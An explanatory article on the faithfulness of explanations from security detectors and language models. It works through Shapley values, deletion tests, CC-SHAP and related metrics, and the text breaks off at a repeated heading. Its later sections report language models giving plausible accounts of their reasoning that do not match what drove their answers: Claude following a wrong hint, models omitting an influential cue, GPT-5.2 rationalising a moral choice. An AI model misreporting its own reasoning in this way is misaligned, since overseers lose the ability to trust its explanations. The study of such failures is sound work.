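# Do the most accurate detection models give the least faithful explanations?

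## What is a detector's explanation, and what makes it faithful?

A detector is a model that decides whether an item belongs to a class its operator wants flagged. The item may be an email, a file, network traffic, a card payment or a forum post. The class may be phishing (messages that impersonate someone trustworthy to steal passwords or money), malware, intrusions, fraud or abuse. Most modern detectors use machine learning, so a training procedure fits the decision rule to labelled examples and nobody writes it by hand. The people who run detectors usually want reasons as well as verdicts, because an analyst has to decide whether to block a sender and a developer has to find out why the payroll email was quarantined. Many detectors therefore come with some kind of explanation.

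Whether the explanation is true of the detector is a separate question. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal, 2025) reported that the language model that caught the most phishing also gave the explanations least aligned with its own decisions. If that held generally, operators could rely less on the explanations of better detectors.

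### A detector small enough to check

Suppose a detector looks for three cues in an email: a sender address that does not match the displayed name, urgent wording, and a link. It scores each email from 0 to 100 and flags anything at 50 or above. Every email starts at 10 points. A mismatched sender adds 30, urgent wording adds 5, and a link adds 10. An email with both a mismatched sender and a link gets another 30 on top of the points for each.

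| Cues present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| urgent wording | 15 |
| link | 20 |
| link, urgent wording | 25 |
| mismatched sender | 40 |
| mismatched sender, urgent wording | 45 |
| mismatched sender, link | 80 |
| all three | 85 |

An email arrives from "IT Support" at an unrelated address, warning that the mailbox closes today and offering a link to keep it open. It has all three cues and scores 85, so the detector flags it.

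A faithful explanation is that most of the score came from the combination of a link and a sender's address that does not match the name, while the urgent wording hardly mattered. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is that the email was flagged because it pressures the reader to act at once. The email does pressure the reader, and that is a classic sign of phishing. But without the urgent wording the score drops only to 80 and the email stays flagged, whereas without the link it drops to 45 and the email gets through. An analyst who believed the unfaithful explanation would wrongly expect the detector to miss a calmly worded version of the same attack.

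### Why accuracy alone misleads

Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector classifies correctly. Recall is the share of bad items that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. How these relate depends on class balance, the proportion of bad items to harmless ones.

Take 10,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing. A detector that never flags anything is right 9,900 times, so its accuracy is 99% and its recall is zero. A detector that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless mail scores lower, at 97.9%, though it is obviously the one to have. (It also raises 198 false alarms, more than two-thirds of all its alerts, which is its own problem.)

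Test collections can be skewed the other way. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) evaluated seven language models on 19,131 phishing websites and 243 benign ones. A detector that flagged every site in that collection would be 98.7% accurate but have a false positive rate of 100%. The study examined the two classes separately and found that the language models caught more phishing sites, while other deep-learning detectors were better at recognizing harmless ones.

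Class balance can even reverse which model ranks as more accurate. Kuikel and colleagues tested their models on 40 emails, half of them phishing. Wizard 7B, an open language model, caught 80% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 5% of the legitimate ones. Llama 7B, another open model, caught 40% and wrongly flagged none. Wizard was therefore more accurate on that set, at 87.5% against 70%. If the same rates held in a mailbox where one email in a hundred is phishing, Llama would be 99.4% accurate and Wizard 94.9%. Calling a detector "the most accurate" therefore means little without stating the class balance. It is safer to report recall and the false positive rate together.

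### Where explanations come from

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method that runs after the model has made its decision. Many of these methods produce an attribution, which scores each input feature for its contribution to the decision.

Occlusion, the easiest method to picture, hides part of the input and measures how far the output moves. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by covering one portion of an image after another with a grey square and monitoring the classifier's output. On the example email, hiding one cue at a time gives 60 points to the sender, 40 to the link and 5 to the urgent wording. These total 105, although the cues together added only 75 points, because the 30-point bonus for combining the sender and the link is counted twice.

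Gradient methods measure how steeply the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. They can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows this with a one-feature network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the feature is responsible for the entire output. The paper's remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral input (the baseline) to the real one.

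LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many copies of the input with some words removed and runs the detector on each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses that model's coefficients as the explanation.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it jointly. A feature's Shapley value is its contribution to the output, averaged over all the orders in which features could be added:

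$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

$D$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any subset of $D$ without feature $i$, $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

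For the link there are four subsets to consider:

- Nothing before it: weight 1/3, and the score goes from 10 to 20, a gain of 10.
- Only the urgent wording before it: weight 1/6, from 15 to 25, a gain of 10.
- Only the mismatched sender before it: weight 1/6, from 40 to 80, a gain of 40.
- Both before it: weight 1/3, from 45 to 85, a gain of 40.

The weighted sum is 25. The same procedure gives 45 for the sender and 5 for the urgent wording. The three add up to 75, the difference in score between this email and one with no cues. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only Shapley values also assign zero to missing features and never lower a feature's attribution when the model comes to depend on it more.

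The link adds either 10 or 40 points, depending on whether the sender is already suspicious. A single number per feature, such as 25 for the link, cannot capture this difference. LIME's linear model has the same limitation, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a faithful explanation of this form may not exist where the model being explained is strongly non-linear around the item in question.

Shapley values also depend on what counts as an "absent" feature. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain two equivalent linear models against an all-zeros baseline. The attribution for gender is 0 when a man is coded as 0, and −10 when the same man is coded as 1. Similarly, if the email detector's baseline is an ordinary company email that already contains a link, the link's Shapley value falls from 25 to 0 and the sender's rises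 from 45 to 60. Both sets of values are right, but the first accounts for why this email scores higher than an empty one, and the second for why it scores higher than normal mail. Calculating exact values for three cues takes eight scores, and each further feature doubles that number, so SHAP tools have to estimate the values for real emails.

A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls such accounts highly plausible but questionably faithful, partly because the model writes the explanation by the same process that produced the answer, without access to any record of that process. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that self-explanations from all 18 models tested helped other models predict what the explained model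 would do on similar inputs. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were still highly misleading.

An interpretable model, such as the points table above, needs no separate explanation because people can read its decision procedure as the explanation. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, classifies linear models, decision trees and rule lists as interpretable, but not neural networks or random forests. A particular detector can still be opaque even if its model type is interpretable. For example, the survey found studies that had replaced feature names with integers, which makes a readable model opaque.

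### Faithful, plausible, stable, correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. Security papers often call faithfulness "fidelity". *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) illustrates the difference between faithfulness and plausibility with two extreme examples. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If users were asked which features they would rely on themselves, and their answer was given back to them as the explanation, it would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

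An odd-looking explanation may therefore misdescribe the model, or it may accurately describe an odd model. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a text classifier that told posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy, and LIME highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" has no bearing on religion, but it appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them labelled atheism, so it was a good statistical predictor of the label.

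An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights never reflect what drove the answer.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or alters the input slightly. It has some connection with faithfulness, because if a model processes two nearly identical emails in the same way and reaches the same verdict, a method that explains them quite differently must be wrong about at least one. But a system that attached "the wording is urgent" to every alert would give perfectly stable explanations, most of them false. An unstable explanation isn't always unfaithful, either. Herrewijnen and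 colleagues point out that deleting a comma can change a language model's output, and a faithful explanation of such a sensitive model will also change with small edits.

Faithfulness is also separate from whether the verdict is correct. Suppose a payroll company sends a genuine payslip notice through a mailing service, so that the address does not match the displayed name, and includes a link. The detector gives it a score of 80 and flags it. The verdict is wrong, but the explanation "mismatched sender plus link" is entirely faithful, and the developer needs it to fix the rule. With the IT Support email, the verdict was correct but the explanation that cited urgency was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore insist that tests of faithfulness should not use the correct labels at all, since a label records what the model should have concluded.

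They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will misdescribe it somewhere, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". A workable test is whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use.

### Two claims under one name

An "accuracy–explainability trade-off" can mean either of two claims. The first, about interpretability, is that the most accurate types of model are harder for people to read. Lundberg and Lee open their paper with this claim. The second, about faithfulness, is that explanations of more accurate models reflect those models less well.

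The interpretability claim can be true while the faithfulness claim is false. Suppose a neural network with billions of parameters reproduced the eight scores in the table exactly. Nobody could read the network, but its Shapley values would still be 45, 25 and 5, because they are calculated only from inputs and outputs. They would describe which cues move its score just as well as they do for the hand-written rule. There is some similar evidence from real models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had language models explain a prediction by editing the input to change it, and counted an explanation as faithful if the edit flipped the model's answer. Faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. In Mayne and colleagues' prediction test, it rose steadily with size in one model family and showed no clear trend among proprietary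 models. Neither study found that explanations became generally less faithful in larger networks, even though those networks are no easier to read.

The faithfulness claim can also hold where the interpretability claim fails. A short rule list might beat a neural network at catching phishing, yet a chatbot might explain its results to the analyst by emphasizing urgent wording that the rules don't check. The more accurate detector would be easier to read but less faithfully explained. In the actual phishing comparison, Llama 7B, Llama 8B and Wizard 7B are all language models with seven or eight billion parameters and are about equally opaque, so a difference in readability can hardly account for a difference in how well their explanations match their decisions.

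The claims differ enough that Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, can call the interpretability trade-off a myth while holding that post-hoc explanations are never fully faithful. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, an explanation based on race could match nearly all the predictions and still misstate what the model computes. That argument applies to any opaque model, accurate or not, so it doesn't support the faithfulness claim, which requires explanations to be less faithful for accurate models than for inaccurate ones.

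## How is faithfulness tested by changing the input?

If a detector flagged an email because of its link, removing the link should lower the score. Perturbation tests change the features that an explanation names, run the detector again and measure how much the score changes. They require only the ability to query the detector, not correct labels or human opinions of the explanation.

### Removing the named features, or keeping only those

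The two best-known tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, come from ERASER, a benchmark that DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define them like this:

$$\text{COMP} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R}) \qquad\qquad \text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Here, $x$ is the input, $s$ is the model's score for the class it chose, and $R$ is the set of features that the explanation names. $x^{\setminus R}$ is the input without those features, and $x^{R}$ is the input with only those features. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the score depended on the named features. Low sufficiency is good because it means those features alone are nearly enough to produce the score. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a high value means the named features are insufficient.

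The phishing email from the previous section has all three cues and scores 85. We remove a cue by looking up the score for the cues that remain.

| Cues the explanation names | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only them | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sender, link | 15 | 70 | 80 | 5 |
| sender, urgent wording | 20 | 65 | 45 | 40 |
| link, urgent wording | 40 | 45 | 25 | 60 |
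| urgent wording | 80 | 5 | 15 | 70 |

The faithful explanation, which cites the sender and link, scores best on both tests, and the one that cites the urgent wording scores worst on both. But these scores need to be compared with chance. Picking two of the three cues at random would average 60 on comprehensiveness and 35 on sufficiency, so a comprehensiveness of 60 is no better than chance here, even though it sounds high.

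The length of an explanation also matters, because removing more features usually lowers the score further. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares explanations made of single tokens (words or pieces of words) with those made of longer spans. To keep the comparison fair, it removes the same number of tokens for every type and adds a baseline of randomly chosen tokens. Another common practice is to average over several lengths. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), for example, computes both scores for the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of tokens.

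### Deletion and insertion curves

An attribution ranks every feature, so a deletion test can remove them one at a time, highest first, and record the score after each removal. An insertion test starts from an emptied input and restores the features in the same order. With a faithful ranking, the deletion curve falls early and the insertion curve rises early. Researchers usually report the area under each curve, where a smaller area is better for deletion and a larger one for insertion. Some report the average drop instead, known as the area over the perturbation curve:

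$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\bigl[s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S_k})\bigr]$$

$S_k$ contains the $k$ highest-ranked features and $L$ is the number of removals. Shapley values rank the email's cues in the order sender, link, urgent wording. Removing them in that order lowers the score from 85 to 25, then 15, then 10, an average drop of 51.25. Removing them in reverse order lowers it from 85 to 80, then 40, then 10, an average drop of 31.25. Insertion separates the two rankings just as clearly, with the score rising from 10 to 40, 80 and 85 in the Shapley order and from 10 to 15, 25 and 85 in the reverse order.

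Curves from real models don't always fall steadily. *CID* (2025), which introduces a way of measuring feature importance, notes that the score can rise again during deletion because features interact or correlate.

### Testing the values as well as the ranking

Faithfulness correlation uses the attribution's actual numbers. It removes many random subsets $S$ of a fixed size and correlates the total attribution of each subset with the drop in score:

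$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S})\Bigr)$$

For the email, the cues' Shapley values are 45, 25 and 5, and the drops from removing one cue at a time are 60, 40 and 5. The correlation between the two sets is 0.99. Doubling every Shapley value wouldn't change it, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

Infidelity does not ignore it. This measure treats the attribution as a forecast of how far the score will fall under a perturbation $I$, and averages the squared error:

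$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

In the email example, $I$ marks which cues to remove, and $\phi^{\top} I$ is the sum of their attributions. Lower infidelity is better. If the test removes one cue at a time, the occlusion values from the previous section (60, 40 and 5) match each drop exactly, so their infidelity is 0, while the Shapley values score 150. If the test removes cues in pairs, occlusion scores 300 because it counts the bonus for sender and link twice, while the Shapley values again score 150. The detector and both explanations are the same in the two calculations, so the choice of perturbations alone determines which explanation looks more faithful.

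Two other checks are easier to pass. The first, monotonicity, tests whether the score rises each time a feature is added, in order of increasing importance. In the email detector every cue raises the score, so every ranking passes, including the wrong ones. The second tests whether the attributions add up to the difference in score between the input and a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, points out that methods designed to add up pass it trivially. In the email example, the values 5, 25 and 45 add up to 75 even if they are assigned to the wrong cues.

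### Moving features between files

Security researchers often count changed verdicts instead of measuring score drops. *LEMNA* (2018), which introduced an explanation method for security detectors, used three tests:

- Feature deduction removes the features that the explanation ranks highest.
- Feature augmentation transplants those features into an item from the opposite class.
- The synthetic test keeps those features and gives all the others random values.

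The result is a positive classification rate, the share of altered items that the detector still puts in the same class as the item being explained. A faithful explanation should produce a low rate after deduction and a high rate in the other two tests.

The sender-and-link explanation passes all three tests on the example email. Without those cues, the email scores 15 and isn't flagged. Adding both cues to a harmless email raises its score to at least 80, and any email that keeps both also scores at least 80 when the wording is varied at random. The urgency explanation fails all three tests. The email still scores 80 and is flagged without the urgent wording, adding urgent wording to a harmless email never raises its score above 45, and only a quarter of the synthetic emails are flagged when the other two cues are each present half the time.

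Removing the top five features in LEMNA's own explanations lowered the rate to 25% or less. For a detector of malicious PDF files, copying five features from one sample to another changed the classification in 75% of test cases.

The tests can favour different methods. Lu and Thing (2022) compared their explanation method, *PhilaeX*, with an earlier one, MPT Explainer, on two PDF malware detectors. PhilaeX did better in the deduction test, but in the augmentation test it did better only when the number of transplanted features was below about 30 for one detector and 50 for the other. If they had reported only augmentation with 60 features, MPT Explainer would have appeared more faithful.

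### What security adds to the requirements

A faithful explanation can still be useless to an analyst if it lists two thousand features or takes an hour. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, therefore set six criteria:

- Descriptive accuracy is faithfulness measured by deletion: how fast the score for the original class falls as the top features go. It has nothing to do with the detector's own accuracy.
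- Sparsity is how few features receive much weight. The study scales the attributions to between −1 and 1 and measures how many lie near zero.
- Completeness means that the method can produce a usable explanation for every possible input.
- Stability, in this study, means that repeated runs on the same input give the same top features.
- Efficiency means that explanations arrive fast enough not to hold up an expert's work.
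- Robustness means that an attacker cannot detach the explanation from the verdict by tampering with the input.

The study applied these criteria to four neural-network systems. Drebin+ detects Android malware from features such as permissions and network addresses, and DAMD detects it from the app's raw instructions. Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF files, and VulDeePecker finds vulnerabilities in source code.

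Three of the six explanation methods (LIME, SHAP and LEMNA) only query the model. The other three (plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP) use its internals. LRP passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. The table gives averages over the four systems.

| Method | Uses the model's internals | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Overlap of top features between runs |
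|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | yes | 0.431 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| LRP | yes | 0.454 | 0.873 | 1.000 |
| LIME | no | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.353 |
| Gradients | yes | 0.600 | 0.867 | 1.000 |
| LEMNA | no | 0.702 | 0.612 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | no | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.279 |

Integrated gradients and LRP performed best, and Warnecke and colleagues recommend them where the model's internals are available, and LIME where they aren't. The methods differed greatly on individual items. For one buffer overflow, integrated gradients highlighted a call that fills a block of memory, while LIME highlighted a later call that copies the block and marked the first call as evidence against a vulnerability. On one malicious app, LRP gave substantial weight to 14 features and LEMNA to 2,048.

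The methods that only query the model did badly on stability because they work from randomly altered copies of the input. On average, fewer than half of their top features reappeared in a second run, and on DAMD the overlap for SHAP was 0.007. They also did poorly at explaining why an app was judged harmless. Removing features from malware often makes it look harmless, but removing them from a harmless app rarely makes it look like malware, so nearly all the altered copies are classified the same way and don't show which features matter. In the Drebin+ data, only 31% of the harmless apps had at least 5% of their copies classified as malware. SHAP returned only zeros for one harmless app.

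LEMNA averaged about three minutes per explanation and needed about an hour for the largest app, while integrated gradients averaged 0.3 seconds. The study judged robustness from published attacks rather than measuring it, and concluded that none of the six methods is robust. It added that many of the attacks would be hard to carry over to inputs such as program code, where a small change can break the program.

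With integrated gradients, explanations appeared more faithful on the more accurate systems, which is the opposite of what the phishing study reported. The area under the deletion curve, which is lower for more faithful explanations, was 0.574 on VulDeePecker (90.8% accuracy), 0.499 on DAMD (94.9%), 0.446 on Drebin+ (98.0%) and 0.206 on Mimicus+ (99.4%). LRP gives the same order, but LIME does not. These areas can be used to rank explanation methods on one system but not to rank the systems, because the tasks differ, the PDF detector uses 135 features while some of the apps have over 500,000, and the researchers had to remove features differently in different systems.

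### An evaluation on real intrusion alerts

Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, ran a similar comparison on data from a working security team. An intrusion detection system at Tallinn University of Technology generated the alerts over 60 days in early 2022, and human labellers marked groups of them as important or irrelevant. The researchers took 10,000 of each, trained a neural network on 80% of them, and tested it on the remaining 4,000, of which it classified 3,985 correctly.

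They then explained 2,000 of its decisions with four methods, three of which were introduced earlier. The fourth, DeepLIFT, compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference input and divides the difference in output among the features.

| Method | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Monotonicity (higher is better) | Largest change in explanation for similar alerts (lower is better) | Overlap with analysts' five key features (higher is better) |
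|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.756 | 78.4% | 0.001 | 0.675 |
| LIME | 0.421 | 59.6% | 0.362 | 0.525 |
| SHAP | 0.396 | 64.5% | 0.025 | 0.474 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.176 | 73.7% | 0.177 | 0.341 |

DeepLIFT scores best in every column. The other three methods rank in opposite orders on the two faithfulness tests. Integrated gradients has the worst correlation but the second-best monotonicity, while LIME has the second-best correlation and the worst monotonicity. Integrated gradients was the best method in Warnecke and colleagues' deletion tests, so its ranking depends on the model and data, on the test, or on both.

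The last column, which Kalakoti and colleagues call reliability, measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. They count an explanation as reliable when it emphasizes the features that analysts consider important.

The paper suggests that security teams may not need to give up detection performance to get good explanations. Its results are compatible with that, but the experiment included explanations of only one network, so it can't show whether explanations of a less accurate network would have been more or less faithful.

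### Three faults in the measurements

The first fault is that removing features creates inputs unlike the model's training data. If the most suspicious words are cut from an email, the detector may be reacting to the gaps they leave. Warnecke and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this difference. The altered copies that LIME and SHAP produce are so easy to tell from real data that an adversary can send them to a second model to hide what the first one does. A method called ROAR avoids the problem by retraining the model after the features are removed, but the test then measures the retrained model instead of the one whose verdict needed explaining.

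The second fault is that "removing" a feature nearly always means replacing it with something. Warnecke and colleagues set features to zero in two of their systems, substituted an instruction that does nothing in the third, and used a vector of zeros in the fourth. Other tests delete words or restore pixels onto a blurred copy of an image. As with the baseline for Shapley values, the choice of replacement can determine the result. If the replacement is a company email that already contains a link, for example, the comprehensiveness of an explanation consisting only of the link drops from 40 to 0.

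A filler that looks harmless also makes deletion tests lopsided. Replacing parts of a flagged file with zeros tends to change its classification to harmless, and the tests can measure that change. A file already classified as harmless usually stays that way whichever parts are replaced. The tests therefore reveal more about why a detector flagged a file than about why it let one through, though missed attacks are the cases an operator may most want explained.

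The third fault matters most for comparing detectors. A score cannot fall below zero, so a detector that starts from a lower score has less room to fall. A less confident version of the email detector, with every score moved halfway to 50, would flag the same emails for the same reasons. The example email would score 67.5, and removing the sender and the link would lower its score to 32.5. Although the explanation is unchanged, comprehensiveness would halve from 70 to 35, making the explanation look less faithful, and sufficiency would halve from 5 to 2.5, making it look more faithful.

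Detectors that differ in accuracy often differ in confidence too, so comparing their raw comprehensiveness mixes the effects of accuracy and confidence. One partial remedy is to divide each drop by the total drop from the full input to the empty one, which gives 93% for both versions of the email detector. This kind of rescaling does not change faithfulness correlation. A random baseline for each detector also helps, because it shows how much removing randomly chosen parts of the input changes that detector's score.

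Weak detectors are also difficult to test this way, since they may not depend on any particular feature, in which case no explanation can score well. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) applied comprehensiveness and sufficiency to models that perform poorly and described this use of the metrics as under-researched. Any claim that explanations get worse as accuracy rises must compare weak models with strong ones, so it relies partly on using the metrics where they have been studied little.

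### How far the tests disagree

Better fillers and rescaling would not bring all the tests into line, because they measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a small model that has four features and gives an input a score of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions of that same score:

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
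|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first, second | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second, third | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third, fourth | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each attribution does best on one test. The first perfectly matches the effects of removing each of the four features on its own, but the model scores only 1 when given only that attribution's top two features. Removing either the third or fourth feature alone has little effect, but removing both lowers the score from 20 to 1.

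Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims, which is not a measurement error that a better procedure could correct. A list of features may mean that the verdict depended on them or that they were enough to produce it, and an attribution may predict what removing each feature would do. They advise deciding which claim the explanation has to support in practice and choosing the test accordingly. An analyst who wants to know whether an email would get through without its link needs a removal test. Someone writing a rule to catch similar emails cares more about whether the named cues are enough by themselves.

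The tests do not always disagree. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated hate-speech detectors trained in different ways and correlated their scores on various metrics. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency had a correlation of −0.52 on HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 English posts, and −0.74 on a Portuguese collection. Since lower sufficiency is better, these negative correlations mean that detectors that did well on one test tended to do well on the other. The paper calls this a trade-off between the two measures, but a trade-off would give a positive correlation.

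Even that agreement in English depends on one of the ten training set-ups, which had both the lowest comprehensiveness (0.260) and the worst sufficiency (0.293). Without it, the correlation calculated from the published scores would be about +0.19, a slight disagreement.

Two versions of the sufficiency test conflict in Muscato and colleagues' results. The usual version deletes every word outside the explanation. A "soft" version scales each word's numerical representation by its importance, which weakens less important words instead of removing them. Lower scores are better in both, so the two should correlate positively, but the correlation was −0.46 for English and −0.21 for Portuguese. Detectors whose explanations scored better on one version tended to score worse on the other.

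## How is a language model's explanation of its own verdict tested?

Perturbation tests require identifying the features an explanation names, but a language model explains its verdict in prose. For example, "The email pressures the reader to act at once" doesn't specify which words to remove. An explanation may also cite things that aren't in the email, such as how the bank normally writes to its customers.

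A language model often gives its verdict first and then writes the explanation with that verdict already in its input. It can therefore build a sensible reason from the email and the verdict, even if something else produced the verdict. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes researchers giving the language model Claude a difficult maths problem with an incorrect hint. Claude wrote convincing steps that led to the hinted result, but the researchers found no such calculation when they traced its internal activity.

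*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) measured how often explanations leave out a known cause. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions began with a sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This sentence made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. Their explanations credited the expert in 1.75%, 0.43% and 6.43% of cases.

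Herrewijnen and colleagues note that asking a model for an explanation can also make its predictions worse, so a detector asked to explain its verdicts may behave differently from the same model without that instruction.

### Tests that edit the input or the reasoning

Most tests change something and check whether the answer and the explanation still fit together. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, describe four main kinds:

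- Counterfactual edits insert words into the input. If adding "confidential" to a harmless email makes the model flag it, and the new explanation doesn't mention that word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.
- Rebuilding the input turns the explanation into a new input. If the model flagged an email because it "asks for a password through a link", it should also flag a message that contains nothing else.
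- Biasing hints add a suggestion such as "I think the answer is A". If the model switches to A without mentioning the suggestion, the explanation counts as unfaithful.
- Corrupted reasoning applies to a chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Testers cut it short, add a mistake or replace it with dots, and count the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. They also paraphrase it, in which case the answer should stay the same.

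All four tests can mislead. An inserted word may change the verdict by drawing the model's attention to another part of the email, in which case an explanation that cites that part is not obviously wrong. The result also depends on how many insertions the tester tries, since trying more makes it more likely that one will change the verdict. Corrupting the reasoning shows little if the model could have answered without it.

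The prediction test that Mayne and colleagues used takes a different approach. A second model predicts the first model's answer to a similar question, once with the explanation and once without it, and the score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the score is 6/20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. Their own explanations helped the predictor more than explanations by other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a self-explanation contains some information that an outside observer lacks.

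The same test exposes serious failures. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it took the active measure of swerving into the men.

### CC-SHAP step by step

Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input token contributed to the model's answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. It doesn't require specially edited inputs or a judgment about what the explanation means.

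Suppose the input is "verify password urgently today" and each word is one token. The model answers "phishing" and gives the explanation "time pressure".

The calculation starts with Shapley values for the answer. They use the formula given earlier for the email detector, except that $v(S)$ is now the probability of the answer token when the model is given only the input tokens in $S$. If the probability of "phishing" is 0.40 without the message and 0.90 with it, the Shapley values divide the difference of 0.50 among the four words, for example as 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.

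Each token of the explanation gets its own set of Shapley values. Let these be 0.02, 0.02, 0.12 and 0.04 for "time", and 0.04, 0.12, 0.24 and 0 for "pressure". The values for "pressure" total twice as much, so it would dominate a simple average. To prevent this, CC-SHAP converts the values for each output token $t$ into contribution ratios:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\phi_i^t|}$$

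$N$ is the number of input tokens. A word that made the output token less likely keeps its minus sign. The ratios are then averaged over the $T$ tokens of the output:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_j^t$$

| Input token | Ratio for "phishing" | Ratio for "time" | Ratio for "pressure" | Average for the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| verify | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| password | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
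| urgently | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| today | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

The last step compares the answer's contributions, $a$, with the explanation's, $e$. CC-SHAP is 1 minus the cosine distance between them, which is the same as their cosine similarity:

$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}} = \frac{0.18}{0.678 \times 0.648} \approx 0.41$$

The answer depended mainly on "verify" and the explanation mainly on "urgently", so the score is well below 1. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2025) interpret a score of 1 as identical contributions, 0 as uncorrelated ones and −1 as exact opposites. The score can fall below zero only if some contributions are negative, and none are in this example.

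CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per item, even though it estimates the Shapley values for $p$ input tokens from only $2p+1$ subsets of those tokens. The subsets are also unlike normal text, as in the earlier deletion tests.

Another limitation is that CC-SHAP ignores what the explanation claims. If a model relied on the word "verify" for its verdict but wrote "I paid no attention to the word 'verify'", this false explanation could still get a high score because the model also needed the word to write it. If the link determined the verdict and the model wrote "The greeting is polite, but the link is suspicious", the explanation could lose points for also drawing on the greeting.

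### How far the tests disagree

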